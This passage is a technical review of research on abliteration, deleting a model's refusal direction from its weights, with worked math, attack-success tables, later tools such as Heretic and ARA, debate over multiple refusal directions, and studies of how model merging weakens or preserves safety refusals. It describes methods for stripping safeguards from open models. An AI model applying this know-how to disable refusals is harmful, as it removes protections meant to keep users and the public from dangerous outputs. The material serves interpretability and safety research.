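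In the experiments for the preview post, the researchers chose the direction only for how well deleting it stopped refusals, and adding it still caused them. The result was therefore not just a product of the later selection step, which required candidates to pass a small version of the addition test. The researchers did not regard this half of the finding as new. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had added a harmfulness direction to the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Neither the deletion test nor the addition test shows that only one direction would pass, and later studies dispute that there is just one.

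### Writing the deletion into the weights

Weight orthogonalization makes the same deletion permanent. It replaces each matrix W that writes to the stream with

W′ = W − rrᵀW

To see that W′ cannot write along r, multiply it by rᵀ. Because r has length one, rᵀr = 1, so

rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0

Whatever z the matrix receives, its output W′z has no component along r.

The calculation removes the r component from each column of W separately. With r = (0.6, 0.8), the column (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), as in the earlier projection example. The new column is at right angles to r because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If the matrix has a second column, (1, 3), its component along r is 3, and removing it leaves (−0.8, 0.6). Both new columns lie on the same line at right angles to r, so every output of the edited matrix does too. For the input z = (1, 2), the original matrix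 gives (4, 7). Removing the r component from that output gives (−0.8, 0.6), which is the same result the edited matrix gives directly.

This shows that the two methods agree for one matrix. Arditi and colleagues also prove it for the whole network, and the argument goes layer by layer. Write P for the deletion, P = I − rrᵀ, so that W′ = PW. When the model runs with deletion, a layer adds Wz to the stream x and P acts on the sum:

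P(x + Wz) = Px + PWz = x + W′z

The last step uses Px = x, which holds if x has no component along r. This is true at the first layer because the embedding matrix that produces x is also orthogonalized. The first layer therefore receives the same x in both versions of the model, computes the same z from it, and outputs the same sum, which again has no component along r. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, through to the output.

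The edit has to cover every matrix that writes to the residual stream. In a model with 32 layers and no positional embedding, that means the token embedding and two output matrices per layer, or 65 matrices. If a layer adds a bias b, the edit replaces it with b − r(rᵀb). The matrices that read from the stream don't change.

Deletion also changes activations on harmless prompts less than the stored steering vectors of 2023 do, because it removes only the component along r that each activation already has. In the earlier example, the average activation along r is 5.4 units for harmful prompts and 0.4 for harmless ones. Deletion sets both to zero, so the harmless activation barely changes. Subtracting a constant 5 units would lower the harmful average to 0.4 but push the harmless one to −4.6, far from anything the later layers normally receive. This may be why deletion got models to comply in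 free text without making their other answers worse.

### Results on harmful requests

Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench to compare the edit with other ways of getting past refusals. In this benchmark, a classifier determines whether a reply carries out the harmful request. They tested six edited models on 159 requests, with and without the developer's default system prompt, the instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message.

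| Edited model | Attack success with system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made a large difference for Llama 2. The edited 7B model carried out 36 of the 159 requests with it and 127 without it. Qwen showed no such gap, and two of its three models carried out slightly more requests with the system prompt than without it. Meta's prompt for Llama 2 contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's does little more than describe the model as a helpful assistant.

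The gap matters for the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. An edited Llama 2 can apparently still refuse when instructed to in the system prompt, perhaps because it follows that instruction as it would any other. The edit would then remove the model's trained tendency to refuse, but not its ability to do so. Anyone who runs a downloaded model also chooses its system prompt, so the figures without one are the better guide to the risk of misuse.

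### Results on other abilities

The researchers then checked whether the edited models had lost anything else. They used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (math word problems) and TruthfulQA. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by this many percentage points:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
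| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, scores change only slightly, some up and some down, as random variation would produce. Across all 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had scores outside the 99% confidence interval of the original. By contrast, Llama 2 lost about 40% of its accuracy when Wei and colleagues removed the most important refusal weights without protecting the others.

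TruthfulQA is the exception, since every model's score fell. Arditi and colleagues point out that its categories, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to the topics that chat models refuse. On this account, the edit made the models less cautious about the claims in the test without making them less knowledgeable in general. The explanation is plausible, and the drops are only one to three and a half points. But the consistent fall also suggests that the direction affects more than refusal, and researchers later found other side effects that these four tests could not have detected.

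### Directions, neurons and attention heads

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons that produce refusals by comparing models before and after preference training for safety. They ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations had changed, then copied the activations of the top 20,000 from the safer model into the less safe one as it generated text. These made up between 2.9% and 5.7% of the neurons, depending on the model, and copying their activations restored over 90% of the safety improvement. Doing the same with 20,000 randomly chosen neurons had no effect. Many of the safety neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but at different activation levels. This overlap fits the losses that Wei and colleagues saw when they removed safety weights outright.

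*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller change, which altered 0.006% of the parameters in Llama 2 7B Chat by making one attention head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. The share of harmful prompts that the model answered rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned Llama, it rose from 27% to 55%. The researchers picked the head that mattered most separately for each prompt, so this does not mean that one particular head controls all refusals. When they instead looked for a head that mattered across a whole dataset, the rate reached 72%. Scaling down a head's output had less effect than disrupting what it attended to. The researchers conclude that such heads mainly extract features that the model uses to recognize a harmful request.

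3% of the weights, 5% of the neurons and a single attention head have each appeared to be responsible for a model's refusals. These findings need not conflict if refusal happens in several stages. An attention head might detect that a request is harmful, MLP neurons might turn this into a signal along the refusal direction, and later layers might turn the signal into words. Disrupting any stage would then stop the refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) supports a large role for the MLPs. It copied weights from aligned models into the matching base models and found that MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of harmful prompts as attention weights did. Layers 8 to 11 contributed the most in both model families. Copying more layers sometimes reduced refusals, which suggests that each layer doesn't simply store its own share of the behavior.

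The important weights also may not form a fixed set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the search for safety weights with ten different sets of harmful prompts. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of weights that all ten searches found by the number that at least one search found. With the gradient-based score that Wei and colleagues used, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.46, and it fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 after they removed the weights that matter for ordinary tasks. The measure is strict, because a weight is excluded from the overlap if even one search misses it. Even so, the result suggests that the 3% of weights in the earlier study depended partly on the prompts used. Weight orthogonalization avoids this difficulty because it blocks all the weights from writing along the refusal direction, so researchers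 don't need to identify which ones do.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They compared the weights of the aligned and base versions of five Llama and Qwen models and found the main directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models, either on math problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along these directions. Compared with using random directions, this made the math training more effective and the harmful training more harmful, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. Harmful and harmless prompts also activated overlapping regions of the stream. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that no linear subspace isolates it.

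This finding can be consistent with the 2024 result because the two studies measure different things. Harmful and harmless prompts can share most of their variation, such as topic, length and grammar, and still differ by a consistent offset along one direction. An analysis of the main directions would then find overlap, while deleting the offset could still stop refusals. The later study does count against the idea that everything safety training changed sits in one separable place, but Arditi and colleagues made a narrower claim, about refusal alone.

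### What the direction represents, and how far the result reaches

"Refusal direction" is a convenient label, and Arditi and colleagues say the direction might represent harm or danger, or nothing a person could name. Their evidence leans toward harm. In base models, which had not yet had any safety training, activations for harmful and harmless instructions already differed along the direction taken from the matching chat model. Post-training may therefore have linked an existing representation of harmful requests to refusal, instead of creating a new one. In a small experiment on one model, they also found that an adversarial string stopped refusals partly by suppressing this direction.

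The paper does not explain how a model computes the direction from a prompt or how later layers turn it into a refusal. It describes its extraction method as a set of heuristics that is probably not the best available, and presents itself as proof that such a direction exists.

Arditi and colleagues tested models released between mid-2023 and April 2024. Unlike many current models, none of these reasons at length before answering. The authors warn that their finding may not hold for larger, closed or later models. When they presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference at the end of 2024, developers had already released newer open models, and the paper's results don't show whether the same edit works on those or on models trained since.

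The method still became popular because it was simple. It needs only two lists of prompts as training data, and the authors put the computing cost at under five dollars, even for a 70-billion-parameter model. Hobbyists adapted it under the name abliteration. In a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a supervisor of the project counted about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, three of them with more than 100,000 downloads. The supervisor had expected little demand before publication because anyone who wanted a model without refusals could already fine-tune one cheaply. The supervisor called that expectation a mistake and guessed that people chose the edit because it was even easier and cheaper, and because others had written good libraries and tutorials for it.

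## Refinements of the edit and the dispute over whether refusal is one direction (2024 to 2026)

A hobbyist known as FailSpy coined the name "abliteration" in 2024 from "ablation", the research term for removing part of a model, and "obliteration", according to Petrov (2026) in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*. FailSpy also published a software library for the edit, and Maxime Labonne wrote a tutorial for the Hugging Face blog in the same year. Other hobbyist tools followed the same method and differed mainly in how they chose a layer. By November 2026, Young could find public versions without refusals for nine of the ten open models in a study of releases from 2024 to 2026.

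Some refinements of the edit still delete one direction but try to do less damage to everything else the model does. Others assume that refusal occupies several directions, and some make no assumption about directions.

### Where zero lies

Deleting a direction sets an activation's component along it to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that zero need not mean "no refusal", because typical activations can lie far from the origin. In the earlier example, harmless prompts averaged 0.4 units along the refusal direction and harmful ones 5.4, so zero was close to the harmless level. If the averages were 20.4 and 25.4, deletion would put both kinds of prompt at zero, about 20 units from anything the later layers normally receive.

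An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Marshall and colleagues add the constant that plain deletion leaves out:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx) + r(rᵀμ) + αd

Here μ is the average harmless activation and d is the average harmful activation minus μ. The first two terms are the familiar deletion. The third restores the level along r that harmless prompts normally have, and the last sets the amount of refusal. Every prompt gets the harmless level when α = 0 and the harmful level when α = 1.

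They tested this on ten open models, including Llama 3 70B, by editing activations at one layer near the middle. When they only added a steering vector, the result still depended on the prompt, because harmful requests already had a high level of refusal before the addition. With the affine edit, α mostly determined whether the model refused. However, Llama 3 8B responded almost identically to harmful and harmless prompts at α = −0.5 and at α = 1.5, rather than at 0 and 1 as the theory predicts.

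The clearest difference appeared in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Plain deletion made it produce random characters, while the affine edit produced coherent text. This is one model of an unusual design, and plain deletion had worked on all 13 transformers in the 2024 study, but it shows that whether plain deletion works depends on where a model's harmless activations lie. Marshall and colleagues edited only activations. A permanent version would have to store the constant r(rᵀμ), for example in a bias, as a steering vector does.

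### Protecting harmless activations and the size of the weights

Another refinement changes the direction. The refusal direction usually overlaps a little with the average harmless activation, so deleting it also removes something that ordinary prompts use. In a 2025 blog post, Jim Lai proposed removing this overlap first, which Young describes as projected abliteration. If u is the harmless average scaled to length one, the new direction is

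r⊥ = r − u(uᵀr)

rescaled to length one. In the earlier example, r = (0.6, 0.8) and the harmless average is (2, −1), which gives r⊥ = (0.45, 0.89). This is how the three edits move the two averages:

| Edit | Harmless average (2, −1) becomes | Harmful average (5, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion of r | (1.76, −1.32) | (1.76, −1.32) |
| Deletion of r⊥ | (2, −1) | (2.8, −1.4) |
| Affine edit with α = 0 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

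Plain deletion makes the harmful and harmless averages equal but moves both. The projected version leaves the harmless average unchanged, but the two averages still differ. The affine edit makes them equal without moving the harmless average, but it requires an added constant.

Lai's second refinement, norm-preserving abliteration, keeps the row lengths of the edited matrices unchanged. Each row of a matrix that writes to the stream produces one entry of the stream. Deleting a direction changes the lengths of the rows, so later layers receive activations on a different scale from the one they were trained with. Norm-preserving abliteration scales every row to length one, deletes the direction, and then restores each row's original length. Restoring the lengths can undo part of the deletion. For example, the output (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to r, but if its second entry doubles, it becomes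 (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r. This effect should be small in a model with thousands of rows, because one deletion changes most of them very little. Young calls the evidence for both refinements thin, since they are documented mainly in blog posts.

A third variant protects chosen inputs from the edit. It collects the main directions V of the activations on prompts whose answers should stay the same, and replaces the planned change ΔW with ΔW(I − VVᵀ). The matrix's output then stays the same for any input that lies entirely within those directions. However, harmful and harmless prompts share many directions, so the constraint may block the refusal edit along with the damage. Young audited the available code and found that it applied the constraint to the matrix's outputs, which does not guarantee that the results for these inputs stay the same.

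Petrov tried to get a purer refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, since a request about hacking differs from a question about cooking in topic as well as harmfulness. In Qwen 3.5 2B, the resulting edits stopped at most one of ten refusals, while the usual unrelated prompts gave edits that stopped all ten. Petrov argues that the difference vector from the matched prompts was too short to have an effect. But the standard edit scales every direction to length one, so length alone should not matter, and the matched prompts may have given a noisier direction. With one small model and ten test prompts, the result suggests only that a cleaner comparison does not necessarily give a better edit.

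### Searching for the best trade-off

Someone making any of these edits has to decide which layers to change and how strongly. Heretic, an open-source tool that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in 2025, automates these choices. It makes an edit, measures two things, and uses the results of earlier trials to choose what to try next. One measure is the number of refusals on a set of harmful prompts. The other is the KL divergence on harmless prompts, which compares the original model's probabilities p for the next token with the edited model's probabilities q:

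KL = Σ p log(p/q)

If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04, whereas identical probabilities would give zero.

The two aims conflict because a stronger edit tends to remove more refusals but also disturb harmless answers more. The search therefore produces a set of candidate edits in which those that leave fewer refusals disturb harmless answers more. The user picks one, for example by setting a limit on the divergence and taking the edit within that limit that leaves the fewest refusals.

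A weak result from a single direction may mean only that the edit was poorly tuned. In *WRDO*, Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026) compared several edits on Qwen3 8B Base. A difference-in-means edit at a fixed, ordinary strength led to unsafe answers on 22% of harmful test prompts, according to one automatic judge. Heretic, which used the same kind of direction but tuned the strength at each layer, reached 77%. The untuned edit reached 81% when the researchers made it stronger.

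The search is also limited by the accuracy of its measures. Heretic counts refusals by looking for typical phrases, and it measures the divergence only at the first token of the reply. Young cites an unreviewed report from a Heretic developer discussion in which keyword matching found three to five refusals per 100 prompts, while a language model judge found more than 33.

### The case for several directions

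Difference-in-means reduces all harmful prompts to one average, which could hide differences between them. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions without averaging. They froze the model and trained a vector by gradient descent toward three goals. Deleting the vector should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones nearly unchanged, while adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

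They then trained several vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, and required that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

should work as well. These mixtures form a cone. With two vectors, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and checked each cone with 256 directions drawn at random from inside it. The least effective directions got worse as dimensions were added, and this happened faster in smaller models.

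Two perpendicular refusal directions can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one such direction, the activations in later layers also pointed less along the other, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter test, counting two directions as independent if deleting either one leaves the activation's alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that came close to this standard, each more effective than a random vector, although the later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, refusals fell further with each additional direction deleted.

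This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but beating the single difference-in-means direction took at least four of the independent directions. The result is also limited because every vector was trained to reproduce the same harmful answers, which came from a model with its difference-in-means direction deleted.

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, start from the possibility that different kinds of harmful request lie in different regions. They describe these regions with a self-organizing map, a grid of points that gradually spreads over the data. For each activation x, the nearest point moves toward it, and that point's neighbors on the grid move a smaller distance:

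w ← w + aθ(x − w)

where w is a point on the map, a is the step size and θ is largest for the nearest point. Piras and colleagues prove that a map with a single point settles close to the average, so difference-in-means is a special case. They used 16 points, subtracted the harmless average from each to get 16 directions, and searched for the best combination of two to seven to delete. The table gives the percentage of 159 HarmBench requests that each edited model carried out.

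| Model | Difference-in-means | One trained direction | Two map directions | Best of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1 | 32.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 45.9 | 75.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 93.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.0 | 76.1 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 96.3 |

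The second column of results uses the method of Wollschläger and colleagues. In Gemma 2 9B, one trained direction does nearly as well as several map directions, so the main problem there was the quality of the direction, not the number of directions. The two Llama models are better evidence for several directions, but the comparison is uneven. A search of up to 512 trials, guided by a judge of harmful answers, chose the map directions, while the difference-in-means edit had no such tuning. Piras and colleagues also could not reproduce the 22.6% that the 2024 study reported for Llama 2 7B with its system prompt. The map directions mostly point in similar ways, which suggests they are more likely versions of one signal than separate signals.

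Evseev and colleagues also reject the plain average, but their method still deletes only one direction per layer. They compute a direction rᵢ for each harmful prompt by subtracting the harmless average, then learn how much each prompt should count:

r = Σ wᵢrᵢ, scaled to length one

On Qwen3 8B Base, edits with learned weights led to unsafe answers on 88% to 91% of test prompts at ordinary strength, compared with 22% for difference-in-means. At the higher strength the gap narrowed, with 91% to 93% for learned weights and 81% for difference-in-means. When all prompts were given equal weight at that strength, one judge rated almost no answers unsafe and another rated 89% unsafe. Evseev and colleagues show that a better single direction exists, but not that several directions need to be deleted.

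Refusal could also have several parts because a model first recognizes harm and then declines. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the chat-format tokens after it. A prompt that tricks a model into answering can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marks the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) follows up on this work in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and reports a similar structure across five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions differ most in the late layers.

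If Zhao and colleagues are right, a model uses one direction to represent that a request is harmful and a second, later in the same process, to trigger refusal. Deleting the second can be enough to stop refusals, so an abliterated model may still represent a request as harmful.

### Distinct directions that act alike

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat it as a person. The directions differed, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

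Adding almost any of the 11 directions had the same effect on refusal rates. On a test set where the original Gemma refused half the prompts, the steered model refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. At this steering strength the model refuses nearly everything, so differences between directions would be hard to see, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. The wording of the responses did vary by direction. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, while another produced short statements of confusion.

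To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features. Different kinds of refusal shared a core of features, and each also had some of its own that affected style or subject. They then computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt. Deleting it reversed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. Most directions from single categories reversed far fewer refusals. Joad and colleagues write that deleting the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with their report that it reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals on the combined test set.

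In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions control refusal. They define this number as the point beyond which extra directions stop improving both addition and deletion. In Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, they extracted one, two, three or five directions with three methods. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and several choices of that direction worked about equally well.

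When the researchers told a model to refuse every request, even five directions did not reliably control its behavior. When they told it to refuse only harmful requests, deleting a single direction still worked. These results partly support the earlier suspicion that an edited Llama 2 still refuses because its system prompt tells it to.

Young cites a similar result from Pan and colleagues (2025), who found that one dominant direction governed refusal in Llama 3 8B and that smaller perpendicular directions, such as one for role-play, adjusted it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes another, in which two directions 81 degrees apart had indistinguishable effects on a small model's behavior. That paper appears to concern questions the model cannot answer, so it supports the general pattern but not a claim about harmful requests.

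### Why several directions need not mean several deletions

Many directions can pass the tests even if a model uses only one. Suppose a model refuses when the first entry of an activation in its later layers is above 2. The activation is (4, 3), so the model refuses. Deleting the direction (1, 0) lowers the first entry to 0. Deleting (0.8, 0.6) also lowers it to 0, and deleting (0.6, 0.8) lowers it to 1.12. All three deletions stop the refusal, and adding enough of any of the three directions would cause one. A range of directions controls the behavior because each overlaps with both the activation and (1, 0), the only direction the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

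Cones alone therefore do not prove that refusal has several mechanisms. The independence test is stronger because it excludes directions that affect each other. But even if refusal has several mechanisms, deleting one may be enough to stop it. Suppose three separate signals contribute 4, 2 and 1 to refusal, and the model refuses when their total is above 5. Deleting the first leaves 3, so the model no longer refuses. If the threshold were 2, the model would still refuse until at least one more signal was deleted.

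Only comparing the effects of equally tuned edits can distinguish these cases. Young likewise concludes from the literature that a many-dimensional representation does not show that removal must be many-dimensional. Stopping refusals with one deletion also does not prove that the model represented refusal in one dimension.

The number of directions removed matters because each extra deletion may remove something the model uses elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' tests, removing three or five directions began to make Qwen 2.5 3B's answers incoherent. In most of the models tested so far, deleting one well-chosen and well-tuned direction removes most safety refusals. Llama 2 7B is the clearest exception, though nobody has yet applied the same search to its single-direction edit.

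### Fitting a change without choosing a direction

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which Weidmann introduced in 2026 and which is now Heretic's default, does not look for a refusal direction. It records what each chosen matrix outputs for harmful and harmless prompts, then fits a change to that matrix. Young gives the quantity it minimizes, which in simplified notation is

a‖H′ − H‖² + b[D(B′, H) − cD(B′, B)]

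H and B are the matrix's original outputs for harmless and harmful prompts, and H′ and B′ are its outputs after the change. D is the average distance to the nearest few outputs in the other set, and a, b and c set how much each term counts. The first term keeps harmless outputs as they were, the second pulls harmful outputs toward harmless ones, and the third pushes them away from the original harmful outputs.

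Deleting one direction moves all activations along the same line, whereas ARA can, within the limited rank of its change, move activations for requests about weapons one way and those for requests about fraud another. ARA also depends more on the prompts used for fitting, and Young warns that the nearest-neighbor distances may overfit them.

Weidmann reports that ARA beats directional edits on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and that directional edits increasingly fail on new models. These claims come from a software discussion, not a published study. Young's November 2026 comparison across model releases had mixed results.

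### Whether this is still editing without fine-tuning

The original edit needed little more than averages and a projection. Later methods use more optimization, which makes "no fine-tuning" harder to defend as a description. Heretic's search is still a direct edit by the definition used so far, and so is ARA, because its gradients stay within one matrix at a time. ARA also doesn't need harmful answers for the model to imitate.

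The weighted directions are closer to training. Evseev and colleagues learn one number per harmful prompt by rewarding edits that produce unsafe answers. One version uses an evolution strategy, which needs only forward runs. The other uses reinforcement learning and updates the numbers with gradients of the model's token probabilities. This second version is end-to-end training with very few adjustable numbers, although the final edit still deletes one direction per layer from the weights. The trained vectors of Wollschläger and colleagues also fall outside the definition, because finding them requires gradients through the full model.

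The same kind of rank-one change can therefore come from averaging a few hundred activations or from a long optimization. The distinction still helps in judging what someone needs to make the change, because ARA can work on one matrix at a time, while end-to-end training must account for how a change in early layers affects the output.

### Reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and may decide to refuse hundreds of tokens into it. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, before the model begins to write. An edit to the weights also affects the later tokens, but a different direction may matter there. *HARC* measures harmfulness and refusal directions during the response as well as in the prompt. Young notes evidence that the chain of thought can itself carry refusal, but switched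 reasoning off in the November comparison, so those results do not settle whether the direction measured at the end of the prompt is the right one for reasoning models.

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The formula W − rrᵀW still applies, but each expert has its own output matrix, and an unedited expert could write the refusal direction back into the stream. The router also reads the stream, so deleting the direction could change which experts it picks.

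*Refusal Steering* (2025) studies a model of both kinds, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, using steering rather than a weight edit. Positions along the measured direction tracked refusal most closely at layer 42, with a correlation of 0.835, so a useful linear signal exists in at least one such model. *Refusal Steering* also concludes that refusal is spread over many dimensions, because many entries of the steering vector are sizeable. That conclusion does not follow, because a vector with many sizeable entries is still one direction, as (0.6, 0.8) is in two dimensions.

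Weidmann's tests on gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, suggest that weight edits can reduce refusals in such models. But the tests are unreviewed, and they don't show whether one direction would be enough after the model reasons at length.

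## What merging does to safety training (2024 to 2026)

Abliteration removes refusals on purpose. People who merge models usually have another goal, such as making a chat model better at math, but a merge can change every weight in the model and may unintentionally weaken its refusals.

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) merged specialist models with several popular methods. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the merged models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. The methods passed on poor alignment along with expertise, so one poorly aligned model could make the merged model unsafe.

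One model in a merge can do this much damage because averaging weights does not average behavior. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal exceeds 3, and a harmful request produces a signal of 5 in an aligned model and 0 in a specialist. If merging averages the signals, the result is 2.5 and the merged model never refuses, even though the aligned model always did. If the threshold were 2, the merged model would always refuse. Real models are more complicated, but a small change in the mixture can still cause a large change in behavior.

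Hammoud and colleagues proposed treating safety as one more skill to preserve when merging models. They generate artificial safety examples along with examples from the specialist models' fields, and use both to choose how much of each model to include. The method requires suitable data and a new search for these proportions for every merge.

### Why results from 2026 differ

Some later merged models still refused harmful requests. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) started from six aligned chat models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned each on five ordinary tasks, such as math and coding, and merged the resulting models in pairs. The merged models from all six families complied with 0.0% of direct harmful requests.

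In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged public chat models as a control experiment and tested them on 520 harmful requests. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges by combining each of three chat models with either a math fine-tune or a public abliterated version of the same model, using four merging methods and five values of the scale λ. They tested the merges on 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models carried out.

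| Study | Ingredients | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two Llama 2 chat models | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Two Llama 3 chat models | 1.0% and 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Two Mistral chat models | 25.0% and 21.9% | 24.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B and math | 20% (Qwen) | 9% at the lowest |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B and abliterated version | 20% (Qwen) | 61% at the highest |
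| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and math | 17% (Llama) | 7% at the lowest |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and abliterated version | 17% (Llama) | 54% at the highest |
| Ma and colleagues | Mistral 7B and either one | 48% (Mistral) | 51% to 65% |

The choice of models to merge explains most of the differences. Zhe and colleagues used only models that were still aligned after fine-tuning, and when Li and colleagues merged unmodified models, the results stayed close to those models. Adding an abliterated model made Qwen and Llama steadily less safe as λ rose. This is unsurprising, because the abliterated model is the only donor in each merge, and a larger λ brings the result closer to it.

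The merging method hardly mattered, as the four that Ma and colleagues compared gave results within 3.5 percentage points of one another. The starting model mattered more, since even the math fine-tune made Mistral less safe. Mistral already carried out almost half of the requests before merging. This suggests that weak safety training is easier to disturb, but the evidence comes from only one model.

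Ma and colleagues found that the apparent safety gain from adding math to Qwen and Llama was mostly an artifact of how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. The tests differ between studies, so the 0.0% in one and the 9% in another are not comparable. Within each study, however, merging well-aligned models did little harm to refusals of plain requests.

Li and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately build models that refuse harmful requests normally on their own but lose their safety when merged, so checking each model separately is not always enough.

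Tests with plain requests can also miss weaknesses that a merged model inherits. Ma and colleagues tried automated attacks, which search for wording that gets past refusals, on 50 of their requests. Qwen with a moderate amount of math added carried out 10% of these requests without an attack and 28% with one. The matching Llama merge rose from 6% to 12%. With a stronger attack, the Qwen merges reached 66% to 76% and the Llama merges 22% to 24%.

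Merging did not cause this weakness. The original Qwen went from 24% to 48% under the first attack, which is worse than its math merges. A merged Gemma 2 9B carried out 2% of plain requests and 60% under the stronger attack, but the unmerged Gemma carried out 64% under that attack. With only 50 requests, the true rate behind Qwen's 28% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 42%. The evidence for a difference between model families is stronger than the evidence that merging affects resistance to attack.

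### When refusal dominates the merge

A merge can also make a model refuse more. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and another to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then merged the two in equal parts.

| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Correct harm level | Refuses disguised harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
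|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

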